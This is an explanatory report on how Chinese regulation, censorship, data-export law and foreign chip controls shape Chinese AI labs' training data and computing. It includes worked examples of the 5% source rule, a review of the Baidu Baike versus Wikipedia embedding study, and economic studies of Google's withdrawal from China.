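The October 2023 draft called for providers to use several sources in each language, including English, and a reasonable combination of domestic and foreign sources. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University that translated the documents, took this to mean that providers had to add more foreign-language content. The version released four months later made foreign data optional with the words "if it is necessary".

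None of the versions sets a ratio of domestic to foreign data. Under the 2025 standard, an assessor checks whether the proportion in a batch is reasonable, but the standard does not define "reasonable". Data from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan counts as foreign. A batch of English physics papers would be almost entirely foreign, and a small company has no way of knowing whether an assessor would object.

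The ban on blocked information could have done the most damage. The draft cited Article 50 of the Cybersecurity Law, which lets the authorities block prohibited information from abroad. The ban could be read narrowly, to cover only the prohibited information itself, such as an article about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, or broadly, to cover everything on a blocked site, including Wikipedia's articles on algebra. TC260-003 made the clause even vaguer by adding a reference to policy documents.

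The clause was already missing from the first draft of the national standard, SAMR's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), which appeared in May 2024. Providers must still filter out illegal content, so the narrow reading still more or less applies. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Baidu helped draft the final standard. They had good reason to want the clause removed, but there is no public record that they asked for its removal.

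The rule on base models mattered most to startups building products on Llama 2. Geopolitechs warned that enforcing it would hurt them. The 2025 standard also omits that rule. Article 7 of the Interim Measures still requires base models to have lawful sources, and a strict official could interpret that as requiring registered models. The risk is smaller now that startups have strong Chinese models to build on.

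Proving where training data came from takes the most paperwork. A provider needs a licence for open datasets, a contract and supporting documents for data it buys, and users' permission to train on what they type. It also needs collection records for web pages it collects itself, and it may not collect pages whose owners have disallowed crawling.

More foreign publishers have been doing that since 2024. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined government-funded news outlets in FineWeb, a large collection of cleaned web text. It found that the number of English pages from editorially independent outlets, such as public broadcasters, fell several-fold from late 2024, while pages from state-controlled outlets fell far less. A Chinese lab that obeys the rule loses the independent pages, as does anyone who uses FineWeb, and neither the Great Firewall nor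 the CAC is responsible.

Chinese labs may have to keep records of distillation. Under a draft companion standard, SAMR's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), providers that fine-tune a model on AI-generated text were to record which version of which model generated it, and when. The final version, SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. If it kept that clause, a lab that fine-tunes its chatbot on Claude's answers is supposed to keep a record of doing so.

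### The 5% rule, worked through

The 5% rule covers 29 kinds of content, including subversion, harm to the national image, pornography, discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. The provider samples a source before and after collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content falls into any of the 29 categories.

Suppose a lab wants a foreign web corpus of 10 million pages. Its reviewers sample 2,000 pages and flag 60 (3%), so the lab may download the corpus. They then flag 70 pages (3.5%) in a second sample of 2,000, and the corpus passes again. If they had flagged 120 pages (6%), the lab would have had to give up the whole corpus, including the roughly 94% of pages that were acceptable.

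A lab that passes must then filter the data and meet two further thresholds. At least 96% of items must be clean in a manual check of at least 4,000 items, and at least 98% in an automated check of at least a tenth of the data. If this corpus were the lab's only training text and the software flagged the same pages, the unfiltered corpus would be 96.5% clean, enough to pass the manual check but not the automated one. To reach 98%, the filter would have to remove only 1.5% of the corpus, or about 153,000 of the 350,000 flagged pages.

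The result depends heavily on what counts as a source, which the 2025 standard defines as a domain name, a data provider, an open dataset "or the like". A ready-made corpus with 6% flagged pages counts as one source, so all of it fails. If the lab collects the same pages itself, each website is a separate source, so the lab can drop the worst sites and keep the rest.

The standard also sets no minimum sample for checking a source. If 6% of a site's pages are bad and a lab checks only 100 pages, the site will pass by chance about 44% of the time. A big web corpus draws on millions of sites, too many for people to read even 100 pages from each, so software must do nearly all of the checking.

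Regulators would find it hard to check the results. TC260-003 let providers assess themselves, and one that failed some provisions could report that it "partially" met the requirements. Under the 2025 standard, an assessor looks at a tenth of the provider's own records of its source checks. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) questions whether regulators can enforce the stricter parts, given the "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in Chinese AI.

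That doubt seems justified for training data, because nobody can read 15 trillion tokens, while an official can test a chatbot's answers in an afternoon. Regulators can refuse to register a chatbot that gives unacceptable answers, and they probably worry much less about its training data.

### What Chinese labs say they train on

The labs' technical reports give only a partial picture, and several of the newer ones name no outside source of text.

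| Model | Report | Training text | What the developer disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B (Tsinghua University and Zhipu, now Z.ai) | 2022 | 400 billion tokens | The Pile, an English collection; WuDaoCorpora, a Chinese one; Chinese forums and encyclopedias |
| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | 2 trillion | Common Crawl, among other sources |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | More maths, code and languages than before; no named sources |
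| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | May 2025 | 36 trillion, in 119 languages | Text extracted from PDFs; text written by earlier Qwen models |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | Four categories: web text, code, maths and knowledge |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | August 2025 | 23 trillion | Web pages, books, papers, social media, GitHub code and FineWeb-2 |

Many of the sources that the labs do name are foreign. DeepSeek combined 91 of Common Crawl's collections for its first language model and discarded about 90% of the documents as duplicates. It extracted 120 billion tokens of mathematical text from the same archive for a mathematics model in February 2024. Z.ai used FineWeb-2, a multilingual version of FineWeb, for languages other than Chinese and English. FineWeb-2 is hosted on Hugging Face, a site that most people in China can't open.

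Zhipu's June 2024 report on GLM-4 lists Wikipedia among the model's training data sources. Four months earlier, TC260-003, which Zhipu had helped draft, had barred blocked information from training data. Zhipu may have finished collecting the data before then, and it doesn't say which language edition it used. But it would hardly have publicized its use of Wikipedia if it had thought the clause covered the whole site, so the narrow reading probably applied in practice.

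The labs were also relaxed about copyright. In its March 2024 report on DeepSeek-VL, a model that handles images as well as text, DeepSeek said it had used about a million e-books from Anna's Archive, a site that distributes pirated books. The Interim Measures may not have applied, because DeepSeek presented the model as research. The disclosure was still surprising, since it came about a week after TC260-003 instructed providers to identify copyright problems in their data.

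Blocking a website does little to keep its text from a lab, which needs to download it only once. The full text of English Wikipedia is a little over 20 gigabytes compressed and would take less than an hour to download at the median speed that Habib and colleagues measured from Beijing. Common Crawl's archive also contains pages from sites that the firewall blocks, so an engineer may have trained a model on thousands of pages from a site they have never been able to open at home.

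At least one Chinese lab has reported that filtering hurt its model's performance. In its 2024 report on DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek said it had removed "contentious content", such as values influenced by regional cultures, from the training data. It blamed this for slightly weaker results on a few tests, including a set of moral questions that it considered mainly American in outlook. The model matched or beat comparable foreign models on most other subjects in the same exam. This is DeepSeek's own explanation, and it did not publish a version trained without the filter, but the results are consistent with a filter that removes opinions but not mathematics.

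### The supply of Chinese text

Chinese text is harder for the labs to get in sufficient quantity than English text. Only about 5% of the pages in recent Common Crawl collections are in Chinese, compared with more than 40% in English. Yet in August 2025 Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration, said that Chinese-language data made up more than 60% of the training data of many domestic models and 80% in some. DeepSeek-V2's corpus was more balanced, with 12% more Chinese than English. At either proportion, a lab has to use nearly all the good Chinese text it can find, repeat some of it, or get more from outside the open web.

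Much of what Chinese people write is in apps such as WeChat, which mostly block crawlers. Tencent owns WeChat and may be able to use some of it, but DeepSeek can't. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) cites this fragmentation and censorship as reasons for the shortage of good Chinese training data. Spam worsens the shortage. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, programmers found that many of the longest Chinese entries in its vocabulary were phrases from gambling and pornography sites.

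Official text makes up a noticeable part of the remainder. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* found that about 1.64% of the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public web corpus, closely matched articles from state-coordinated media. That is about 41 times the share that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned Communist Party plenums, up to 24% matched.

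Li and colleagues got a much lower figure, 0.2%, for the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2. They counted only pages on the state outlets' own websites, while the CulturaX study also counted copies on other sites. The difference suggests that most official text reaches a corpus through reprints, so a lab couldn't remove it just by excluding the websites of Xinhua and the *People's Daily*. Labs have no obvious reason to remove it, since official text is the least likely to break the 5% rule.

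Chinese-language encyclopedias are even more one-sided. Baidu Baike, Baidu's censored online encyclopedia, has more than 27 million entries, according to IGCC's *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, while Chinese Wikipedia has 1.3 million. More than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, where the firewall blocks Wikipedia, so few potential contributors to the Chinese edition can easily reach it.

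### Baidu Baike against Chinese Wikipedia

Yang and Roberts (2021) used the difference between the two encyclopedias to study how censored text affects a language system. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, they compared two sets of word embeddings, one made from each site with the same method. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, calculated from the words that tend to appear near it, so words used in similar ways get similar numbers.

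Yang and Roberts then measured whether political terms were closer to words such as "stability" and "prosperity" or to words such as "chaos" and "decline". Words for democracy were half a standard deviation more negative in the Baidu Baike set than in the Wikipedia set, and words for the Communist Party were about one standard deviation more positive. Some results depended on the comparison words. Words for freedom, for example, were clearly more negative in the first test, but not when they used a general list of positive and negative words.

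Censorship also removes information. Of 18 dissidents and other people the Party condemns, two-thirds had more pages linking to them on Chinese Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Chinese Wikipedia was then one-sixteenth the size.

For Chinese AI progress, the most useful part of the study is a practical test. Yang and Roberts trained programs to judge whether a news headline was positive or negative, using about 5,000 labelled headlines and one or other set of embeddings. They then tried the programs on more than 12,000 headlines about politically sensitive subjects:

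| Type of program | Accuracy with Baidu Baike | Accuracy with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 76.83% | 76.29% |
| Support vector machine | 77.12% | 76.68% |
| TextCNN, a small neural network | 82.84% | 81.60% |

Programs that used the censored encyclopedia, Baidu Baike, did at least as well each time, but they made different mistakes. They were more likely to rate headlines about freedom, democracy and protest as negative. One gave a negative label to a headline in which Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan did. The censored text had changed the programs' political associations without making them worse at the task overall, even though it should have hurt their performance most on sensitive headlines.

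Yang and Roberts acknowledge that their study can't separate the effect of censorship from that of other differences between the two sites. Baidu Baike's much larger size may have offset some of the harm. Judging headlines is also very different from writing software or proving theorems, and a modern Chinese model is trained on both encyclopedias along with trillions of words from abroad. The results make it unlikely that censored Chinese text does much damage to general ability, but they are too old and narrow to rule it out.

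Foreign developers also need Chinese data and can't avoid censored text, so American labs share part of any disadvantage it causes. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English.

### Corpora built by the state

Article 6 of the Interim Measures provides for public platforms for training data, and state bodies began building Chinese corpora before the Measures existed. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced WuDaoCorpora, a collection of about 3 terabytes of text, but released only 200 gigabytes to the public. In late 2023 the academy began publishing a second collection, drawn from websites in mainland China, which had grown to about a terabyte by September 2024. The Cyber Security Association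 of China, an industry body overseen by the CAC, released a corpus of about 120 gigabytes in December 2023.

These are small by the standards of a frontier lab. A terabyte of Chinese text holds about 330 billion characters, or very roughly 250 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of what Alibaba used to train Qwen3, and much of it probably overlaps with pages Alibaba already had. The National Data Administration has announced far larger totals of more than 35,000 "high-quality datasets" and 400 petabytes of data by mid-2025, but most of that is unlikely to be text that would be of much use for training a general model.

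A small startup might benefit more from the public corpora. They come with a licence and a named publisher and are very unlikely to fail the 5% test, so using them saves a good deal of compliance work. But a startup that relied on them alone would have almost no English text, very little code and only a fraction of the world's scientific papers.

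## Rules on sending data and models out of China

China's cross-border data laws mainly cover data that leaves the country. They don't require a lab in Beijing to get permission to download a foreign dataset. If the lab can't get the data, the likely causes are the Great Firewall, a slow connection or a refusal by the foreign provider. Since April 2025, for instance, a US Justice Department rule has barred American companies from selling large sets of Americans' health, genetic or financial data to Chinese buyers.

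The laws still affect labs when they have to send something abroad to get foreign help, such as when they use a foreign coding assistant. A company that rents chips in Malaysia has to send its training data there, and a foreign research partner will usually want to see the records.

### What may leave, and how

Two laws passed in 2021 set the categories of data. The Data Security Law singles out "important data", which could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if it leaked, and "core data", a smaller group that the state guards more closely. The Personal Information Protection Law deals with data about identifiable people. It is stricter about sensitive information, which includes health, biometrics, bank accounts, movements and anything about a child under 14.

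The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024) set today's thresholds and loosened the earlier rules. Companies count the people whose data they have exported since 1 January of the current year.

| Data leaving China | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Data with no personal information or important data | None |
| Personal information collected abroad and processed in China, with nothing Chinese added | None |
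| Non-sensitive information on fewer than 100,000 people | None |
| Non-sensitive information on 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Non-sensitive information on 1 million people or more, or sensitive information on 10,000 or more | CAC security assessment |
| Important data, in any amount | CAC security assessment |

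Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, can't use the thresholds and generally need the assessment.

For a security assessment, the company studies the risks itself and then applies through the CAC's provincial office, enclosing its agreement with the foreign recipient. Once the CAC accepts the application, it has 45 working days to decide, or longer for difficult cases. An approval lasts three years. The standard contract is quicker. The company and the recipient sign the CAC's template, and the company files it with the provincial office along with an assessment of the risks to the people whose data is sent. For certification, an approved body checks the company's arrangements. Detailed rules for this route took effect on 1 January 2026, according to CMS's *China issues Measures for the Certification of the Cross-Border Transfer*.

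The 2024 change mattered a lot to AI companies. Under the CAC's 2022 rules, a company that handled data on more than a million people needed an assessment before it exported data on even one of them. Nearly every company with a successful chatbot would have needed one. Since the change, the CAC has counted only the people whose data leaves China.

Important data was a bigger worry, because companies had no complete list of what it included. Since 2024 they have had to apply for an assessment for important data only if the authorities have notified them or publicly listed the data as important. The CAC has said it won't penalise a company simply for failing to identify important data if its sector has no standards and nobody has notified it, according to Conventus Law, a legal news site.

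The thresholds still applied in 2026, as the legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) confirms, but several details changed. Free-trade zones may draw up "negative lists" of data that must go through an export procedure, and companies in the zone can export anything else without one. Shanghai expanded its list in May, which made compliance easier, according to China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026). DLA Piper's *China new guidance on data transfer and identification of important data* (2026) reports that eight government bodies published guidance in February on exporting data from vehicles. This helps developers of self-driving systems work out which of their data counts as important. Companies that hold important data must assess their security every year, and new rules on how to do so took effect on 20 August, according to CMS's *China Releases Measures for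 Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026).

Enforcement has become tougher. *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (China Briefing, July 2026) reported the largest penalty so far for an unlawful data export, 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million). The Shanghai regulator fined the travel company Ctrip for exporting personal information without the required assessment, but did not explain exactly what Ctrip had done. Fines for serious violations can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, which is large enough to concern even a frontier lab.

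### Training on rented chips in Malaysia

By late 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres to use Nvidia chips that American rules kept out of China, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times. DeepSeek, which had bought many chips before the bans, trained its models in China.

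The Chinese rules that apply depend on what is in the training data. For example, a company may have downloaded foreign web pages to Beijing for cleaning. Any personal information in them comes from abroad, so the company can send the pages out again without going through an export procedure, as long as it has added no Chinese personal information or important data.

The second is pages from Chinese websites, which contain the names and personal details of millions of people. The privacy law still covers personal details after they are published, so on a strict reading the company would need a security assessment to export any large Chinese web corpus. There is no well-known case of the CAC demanding one.

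The third is two million users' conversations with the company's chatbot. These need an assessment because they exceed the general limit of a million people. They would probably also exceed the limit of 10,000 people for sensitive information, since many users will have mentioned an illness or a bank account. The company should keep the conversations separate from the foreign pages, because the pages would lose their exemption if the two were mixed during processing.

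The easiest solution is for the company to pre-train its model in Malaysia on public text, then bring the weights back to China and fine-tune them there on its users' or clients' data. People in the industry told the Financial Times that fine-tuning had to stay in China because Chinese companies were not allowed to move private data out. The law isn't that strict, but a company finishing a project for one client may not want to wait months for approval. Fine-tuning usually needs far less computing power than pre-training, so having to use whatever chips are available in China should be a relatively small disadvantage.

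### Why engineers carried hard drives abroad

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each carrying 15 hard drives. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training an AI model, according to Huang and Lin's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Wall Street Journal, 2025). The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report (Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used*, 2025).

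American chip controls were the reason for going to Malaysia. Bandwidth was the reason for the hard drives, since the engineers thought that sending so much data over the internet could take months. That is a reasonable estimate for a modest connection:

| Connection | Time for 80 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 100 Mbps licensed line | 74 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | 7.4 days |
| 10 gigabits per second | 18 hours |

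Zhu and colleagues found that traffic entering China slowed much more than traffic leaving it, so the company's problem was probably the size of its own connection rather than the Great Firewall.

Huang and Lin do not mention Chinese data law, but it would have applied to the drives, because carrying data out of the country counts as exporting it, just as uploading it does. The company may have been glad that nobody in Beijing was likely to read the drives, but Huang and Lin give other reasons for its precautions. The engineers split the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs. The company also set up a Malaysian business with local directors, because Nvidia and its suppliers were checking more carefully who used their chips.

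Before the flight, the engineers spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program, because major changes would be hard to make once the data was abroad. They returned with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights. They could have downloaded these instead of carrying them, since 500 gigabytes would take about 17 hours at the median speed that Habib and colleagues measured from Beijing.

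American law did not forbid data centres abroad from renting out chips in this way. US regulators had treated remote computing as outside export controls since 2009, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) by the law firm Wiley Rein. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the Commerce Department now makes "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier arrangements were legal.

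The Commerce Department's rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much a group of chips can compute. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. If the 300 servers in Malaysia each held eight H100s, a common arrangement, they would have had more than three times the limit. With eight of the older A100 chips each, they would have been just under it.

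Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the user is an American company. If the US government enforces the rule strictly, Chinese labs could lose much of their overseas computing power even when the Chinese government allows the data to leave.

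### Pasting company code into a foreign assistant

If a developer at a Hangzhou startup pastes the company's code into Claude to find a bug, the data export rules require no procedure as long as the code contains no personal information and the authorities have not told the company that it holds important data. The startup may still forbid sharing the code to protect its trade secrets, and China has a separate law for state secrets.

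The startup has more obligations if the pasted text contains customer records. If the developer includes a test database with the names and email addresses of 200 real customers, the startup has nothing to file, because it is well below the limit of 100,000 people. But it must still tell the customers where their data is going and normally get their separate consent, which hardly any company would do to fix a bug.

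If the database also contains bank account numbers, sending even one customer's number abroad requires a standard contract or certification, and both require the foreign recipient to accept legal obligations. Anthropic refuses Chinese customers, so it is very unlikely to accept them. A startup that reaches Claude through a relay service may not know who receives the data. The only practical way to comply is to remove the records or replace them with invented ones before asking Claude for help.

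This restriction is a small nuisance for most programming, but it matters more to a lab working on its own chatbot, because real conversations with users are often the most useful evidence of a fault. The lab's engineers can't lawfully paste a large collection of these conversations into a foreign model without going through the required procedure, though they can analyse them with a Chinese open-weight model on the company's own computers.

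The rules probably also discourage people from sending code they could lawfully send. An article from CUHK Business School in Hong Kong quotes a Professor Jiang as saying that concern for data security makes Chinese firms wary of foreign AI models. A manager who is unsure what is in thousands of files may find it simpler to ban a foreign AI assistant than to check the files.

Anthropic has accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of forwarding customers' questions to Claude, which would be the same act on a far larger scale. If the accusation is true, and at least 10,000 of those customers revealed something about their health or finances in a year, the companies would have needed a security assessment.

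### Sharing hospital records with a foreign partner

If a Shanghai hospital wants to share the scans and medical records of 8,000 lung patients with a British university that is building a diagnostic model, it needs a standard contract or certification, because medical records are sensitive personal information. The hospital must assess the risks and agree terms with the university. It must also tell the patients that the university will receive their records, explain why, and get their separate consent. This may well take longer than the paperwork, because the hospital has to trace 8,000 former patients.

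A hospital that sends 12,000 patients' records abroad in a year would need a security assessment. It can't avoid this by dividing the records among several partners, because the 10,000-patient limit applies to everything it exports in the year. Sending 6,000 patients' records to Britain and 5,000 to Germany would exceed the limit. The hospital would also need an assessment for a much smaller set if the authorities had classed the records as important data.

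The 2024 Provisions exempt data shared in academic cooperation only if it contains no personal information. Fully anonymised patient records would therefore qualify, but removing every detail that could identify a patient may also remove what the researchers want to study. Replacing names with codes is not enough if the hospital keeps the list linking them. Letting foreign researchers view the records remotely also counts as an export. Genetic data is subject to additional rules, including a separate security review before a hospital gives foreigners the genome sequences of more than 500 people.

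The university can instead send its training program to Shanghai, where the hospital runs it on its own computers and sends only the trained weights or summary statistics to Britain. The hospital should still check the weights, because a model can memorise parts of its training data. With this arrangement, the British researchers cannot look at an unusual scan to see why the program got it wrong.

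These rules have little effect on general-purpose labs, since few hospital records go into a chatbot's pre-training corpus. They could hurt Chinese medical AI companies that need foreign data to test whether their products work on patients elsewhere, because foreign hospitals are less likely to share records if they get nothing comparable in return.

### New controls on releasing models

Reuters reported on 7 July 2026 that the Commerce Ministry had led meetings with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. PYMNTS's *China Weighs Blocking Foreign Access to Top AI Models* (2026) reports that participants discussed both open-weight models and those that a company keeps on its own servers. Officials also raised the idea of making leaks of AI technology a national security offence. At that stage the options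 still ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026).

The proposal of 16 October would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of controlled technology exports, a much milder step than banning foreign access. According to CSET, one part of the catalogue lists technologies that may not be exported under any circumstances, and the other lists those that may be exported with restrictions. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, cited in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), said exports of models trained on core data would be banned and exports of models of any size trained on important data would be restricted. A lab that trains on such data could therefore limit where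 it can later release the model.

The draft also sets thresholds based on size and ability: more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the ten most capable models in the world. The training threshold is about 30 times what DeepSeek needed to train V3 in 2024, by the usual estimate. The top-ten threshold is harder to apply because rankings disagree and a model can drop out of the top ten within weeks.

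Open-weight releases would get automatic licences, and technology already in the public domain would fall outside the controls. So for now the proposal is more likely to create paperwork for labs than to lose them foreign users. Using servers abroad could be more difficult. In a statement published with the draft, the Commerce Ministry offered automatic licences to Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad. But many labs rent servers from foreign owners, and they might need an ordinary licence to send a restricted model to those servers.

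Public comment on the draft rules closed on 15 November. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that companies must register certain transfers, including licences for foreign users, until the final rules take effect. On 22 October, the CCTV-affiliated account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could release models openly and license them abroad. The two companies did not immediately comment. If the announcement is accurate, their registration took six days at most, but officials may have sped it up because the companies are well known and quick approval would reassure others.

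Beijing's main stated reason is security. The Commerce Ministry cited systems that write and alter malware on their own, which criminals or hostile groups could use against power grids, government networks and military systems. The concern is plausible, since the risk-analysis firm RANE judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities (*China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models*, 2026). The ministry also noted that other major economies control such exports, and said it was not targeting any country. Rivalry probably matters too, since the July talks came after the US restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models on 12 June.

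Stricter limits could deprive Chinese labs of a good deal of free work by developers abroad, who report faults in open-weight models, adapt them to other chips and compress them for smaller computers. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Hugging Face started a project to reconstruct the parts of the training process that DeepSeek had not published. Within weeks the project shared a dataset of about 220,000 maths problems with solutions generated by R1, which anyone, including Chinese labs, could use.

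Access through an API or an app would not replace published weights. A lab earns revenue from such access and learns how people use the model, but outsiders can't inspect or fix the model itself. A foreign bank or hospital may also be unwilling, or legally unable, to send its records to a server in China, though it could run the same model on its own computers if the weights were published. If Chinese labs stopped publishing their best weights, many of these users would probably move to an open model from another country, and the developers who write fixes would follow them. The labs would gain some secrecy, because American competitors could no longer study their best work in detail.

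## What studies of earlier information blocks found

No published study seems to measure how much China's controls on foreign data, models or tools have hindered an AI lab. Economists have studied what happened to researchers, inventors and programmers who suddenly lost access to Google or ChatGPT. Nearly all of these studies use the same statistical method, and its weaknesses affect how far their results apply to AI.

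### How difference-in-differences works

If Chinese researchers publish fewer papers after a block, the block may not be the reason. Funding may have dried up, or journals may have become harder to get into. Difference-in-differences tries to remove such causes by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Here is an invented example, in papers per year:

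| | Before the block | After the block | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mainland researchers | 50 | 45 | −5 |
| 100 Hong Kong researchers | 40 | 44 | +4 |

If the mainland group would otherwise have gained 4 papers, as the Hong Kong group did, then the block cost it 9 papers, not 5. Economists usually estimate this with an equation:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + β(Treatedᵢ × Afterₜ) + εᵢₜ

Y is the output of researcher i in year t. α stands for that researcher's usual output, λ for whatever affected everyone that year, and ε for chance. "Treated" is 1 for mainland researchers and 0 for the others, and "After" is 1 once the block has begun and 0 before. Their product is 1 only for mainland researchers after the block, so β measures the extra change in their output. In the example, β is −9 papers per 100 researchers.

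Several of the studies measure proportional changes instead. Output in Hong Kong grew by 10%. At that rate, the mainland group would have gone from 50 papers to 55, but it published 45, which is 18% fewer.

Both versions assume that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the block. Researchers can check whether they did so before the block, but not whether they would have continued to. The method also can't separate the block's effects from those of anything else that happened only in mainland China at the same time.

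### Google's withdrawal in 2010 and the block of 2014

Google's search engine left China in two stages. In January 2010, after hackers in China attacked the company, Google decided to stop censoring results on google.cn. In March it began redirecting users to its Hong Kong site, and on 30 June it stopped doing so automatically. The Great Firewall blocked Google and its related services completely on 1 June 2014.

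Chinese scientists expected losing Google to harm their work. *A land without Google?* (Qiu, 2010) reported on a survey that the journal Nature ran while Google was threatening to leave China. Three-quarters of the 784 respondents mainly used Google for online research, according to TahawulTech's *Chinese scientists find Google invaluable, study says*. Nearly 48% said that losing it would hamper their research "significantly", and another 36% said "somewhat". The Independent's *Losing Google 'would hit Chinese science hard'* adds that 78% expected international collaborations to suffer. But respondents were predicting these effects, and 45.5% also said they would use Baidu, the main Chinese search engine, if Google left.

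It is not clear how much access people lost in 2010. Some economists treat that year as the point when Google's search engine became unavailable in China. Others think it stayed available until 2014 but became less popular. The second view seems closer to the truth, at least for academics, who were apparently still using Google when the full block began in 2014. At the time, the Los Angeles Times' *China broadens crackdown on Google services* (2014) reported that Google was particularly popular with academics and quoted a Beijing journalism professor who was having trouble downloading material.

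Studies of the 2010 events therefore measure the effect of a partial loss of access and, if their data run past 2014, of the complete loss that followed. Studies of the 2014 events measure only the change from partial to complete loss, among people who had already had four years to find alternatives.

### Economists after 2010

Hussinger and Palladini (2024), in *Information accessibility and knowledge creation*, studied academic economists from 2007 to 2017. They chose economists because they need no laboratory equipment and publish nearly everything in journals, so a loss of information should show up fairly directly in the number of papers. The study compared the English-language journal publications of 1,141 economists at mainland universities with those of 1,004 in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

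The mainland economists' output fell by about 28% relative to the others, and citations to their work fell by about 30%. In both figures, co-authors share the credit for a paper. The average mainland economist lost about 0.08 of a paper a year, or one single-author paper about every 12 years. The percentage drop in output is large partly because most economists publish little in English.

| Mainland economists | Change in papers | Change in citations |
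|---|---|---|
| All | −28% | −30% |
| With foreign co-authors | −20% | −22% |
| Top quarter by earlier citations per paper | −39.5% | −37.5% |
| Bottom quarter | −20% | No clear change |

Foreign co-authors seem to have reduced the loss, probably because they could pass on papers and news that were harder to find without Google. About two-thirds of the mainland group had such co-authors, so by a rough calculation the remaining third must have lost around 40% or more. The most cited economists lost the most, perhaps because they had depended more on recent foreign work. After 2010, mainland economists also cited new papers less, which fits this explanation.

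The timing of the drop fits less well. It appeared in 2011, but most papers published that year were presumably well under way before Google left. Hussinger and Palladini suggest that authors took longer to answer referees' final comments, and that many lesser-known journals review papers within a year. They checked this by looking separately at economists who had published in the leading journals, where review takes longer, and found no effect. That supports their explanation, but the check used only about 300 yearly observations, and all of these economists had foreign co-authors.

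The effect also faded over time, even though China blocked Google completely in 2014. Economists may have found other ways to search by then, or something other than reduced access to Google may have caused part of the drop in 2011.

The way the study selected economists could also have made the mainland group's output fall faster. The study includes only people who published both before and after 2010, and each person enters the data in the year of their first publication. That year always has at least one paper, so newcomers' average output tends to fall afterwards. If the mainland group had more newcomers, its output would have dropped faster even without the loss of Google. Hussinger and Palladini got similar results when they allowed for career length and when they matched economists by earlier output, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

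The same rule excluded more than 39,000 authors, including everyone who started publishing after 2010, so the study can't show whether mainland economics as a whole suffered. The study also left out people who moved abroad or held posts in two countries, who were probably among the most successful.

### Patents after 2010

Kong, Lin and colleagues (2022) found in *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* that corporate innovation in China also suffered after Google's withdrawal in 2010. They compared Chinese firms that had cited foreign patents before the withdrawal with Chinese firms that had not. The first group then produced fewer and less-cited patents. The effect lasted, and it was stronger in industries where foreign technology dominated and for firms with few other sources of foreign information.

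The study's online appendix shows that Baidu could be a poor substitute for Google. Searching Google for a US patent number returned pages about the patent. Baidu treated the same number once as a parcel-tracking code and once as an amount of foreign currency.

The appendix also repeats the analysis with 2012 as the start of the shock, because Google's withdrawal was gradual. On that basis, firms that had relied on foreign patents filed roughly 29% fewer patents and received roughly 38% fewer citations than the comparison suggests they otherwise would have. These percentages are approximate because the study added one to every count before taking logarithms, which distorts the figures for firms with few patents. Independent inventors who had previously cited foreign patents also became 4.3 percentage points less likely to file a successful patent in a given year.

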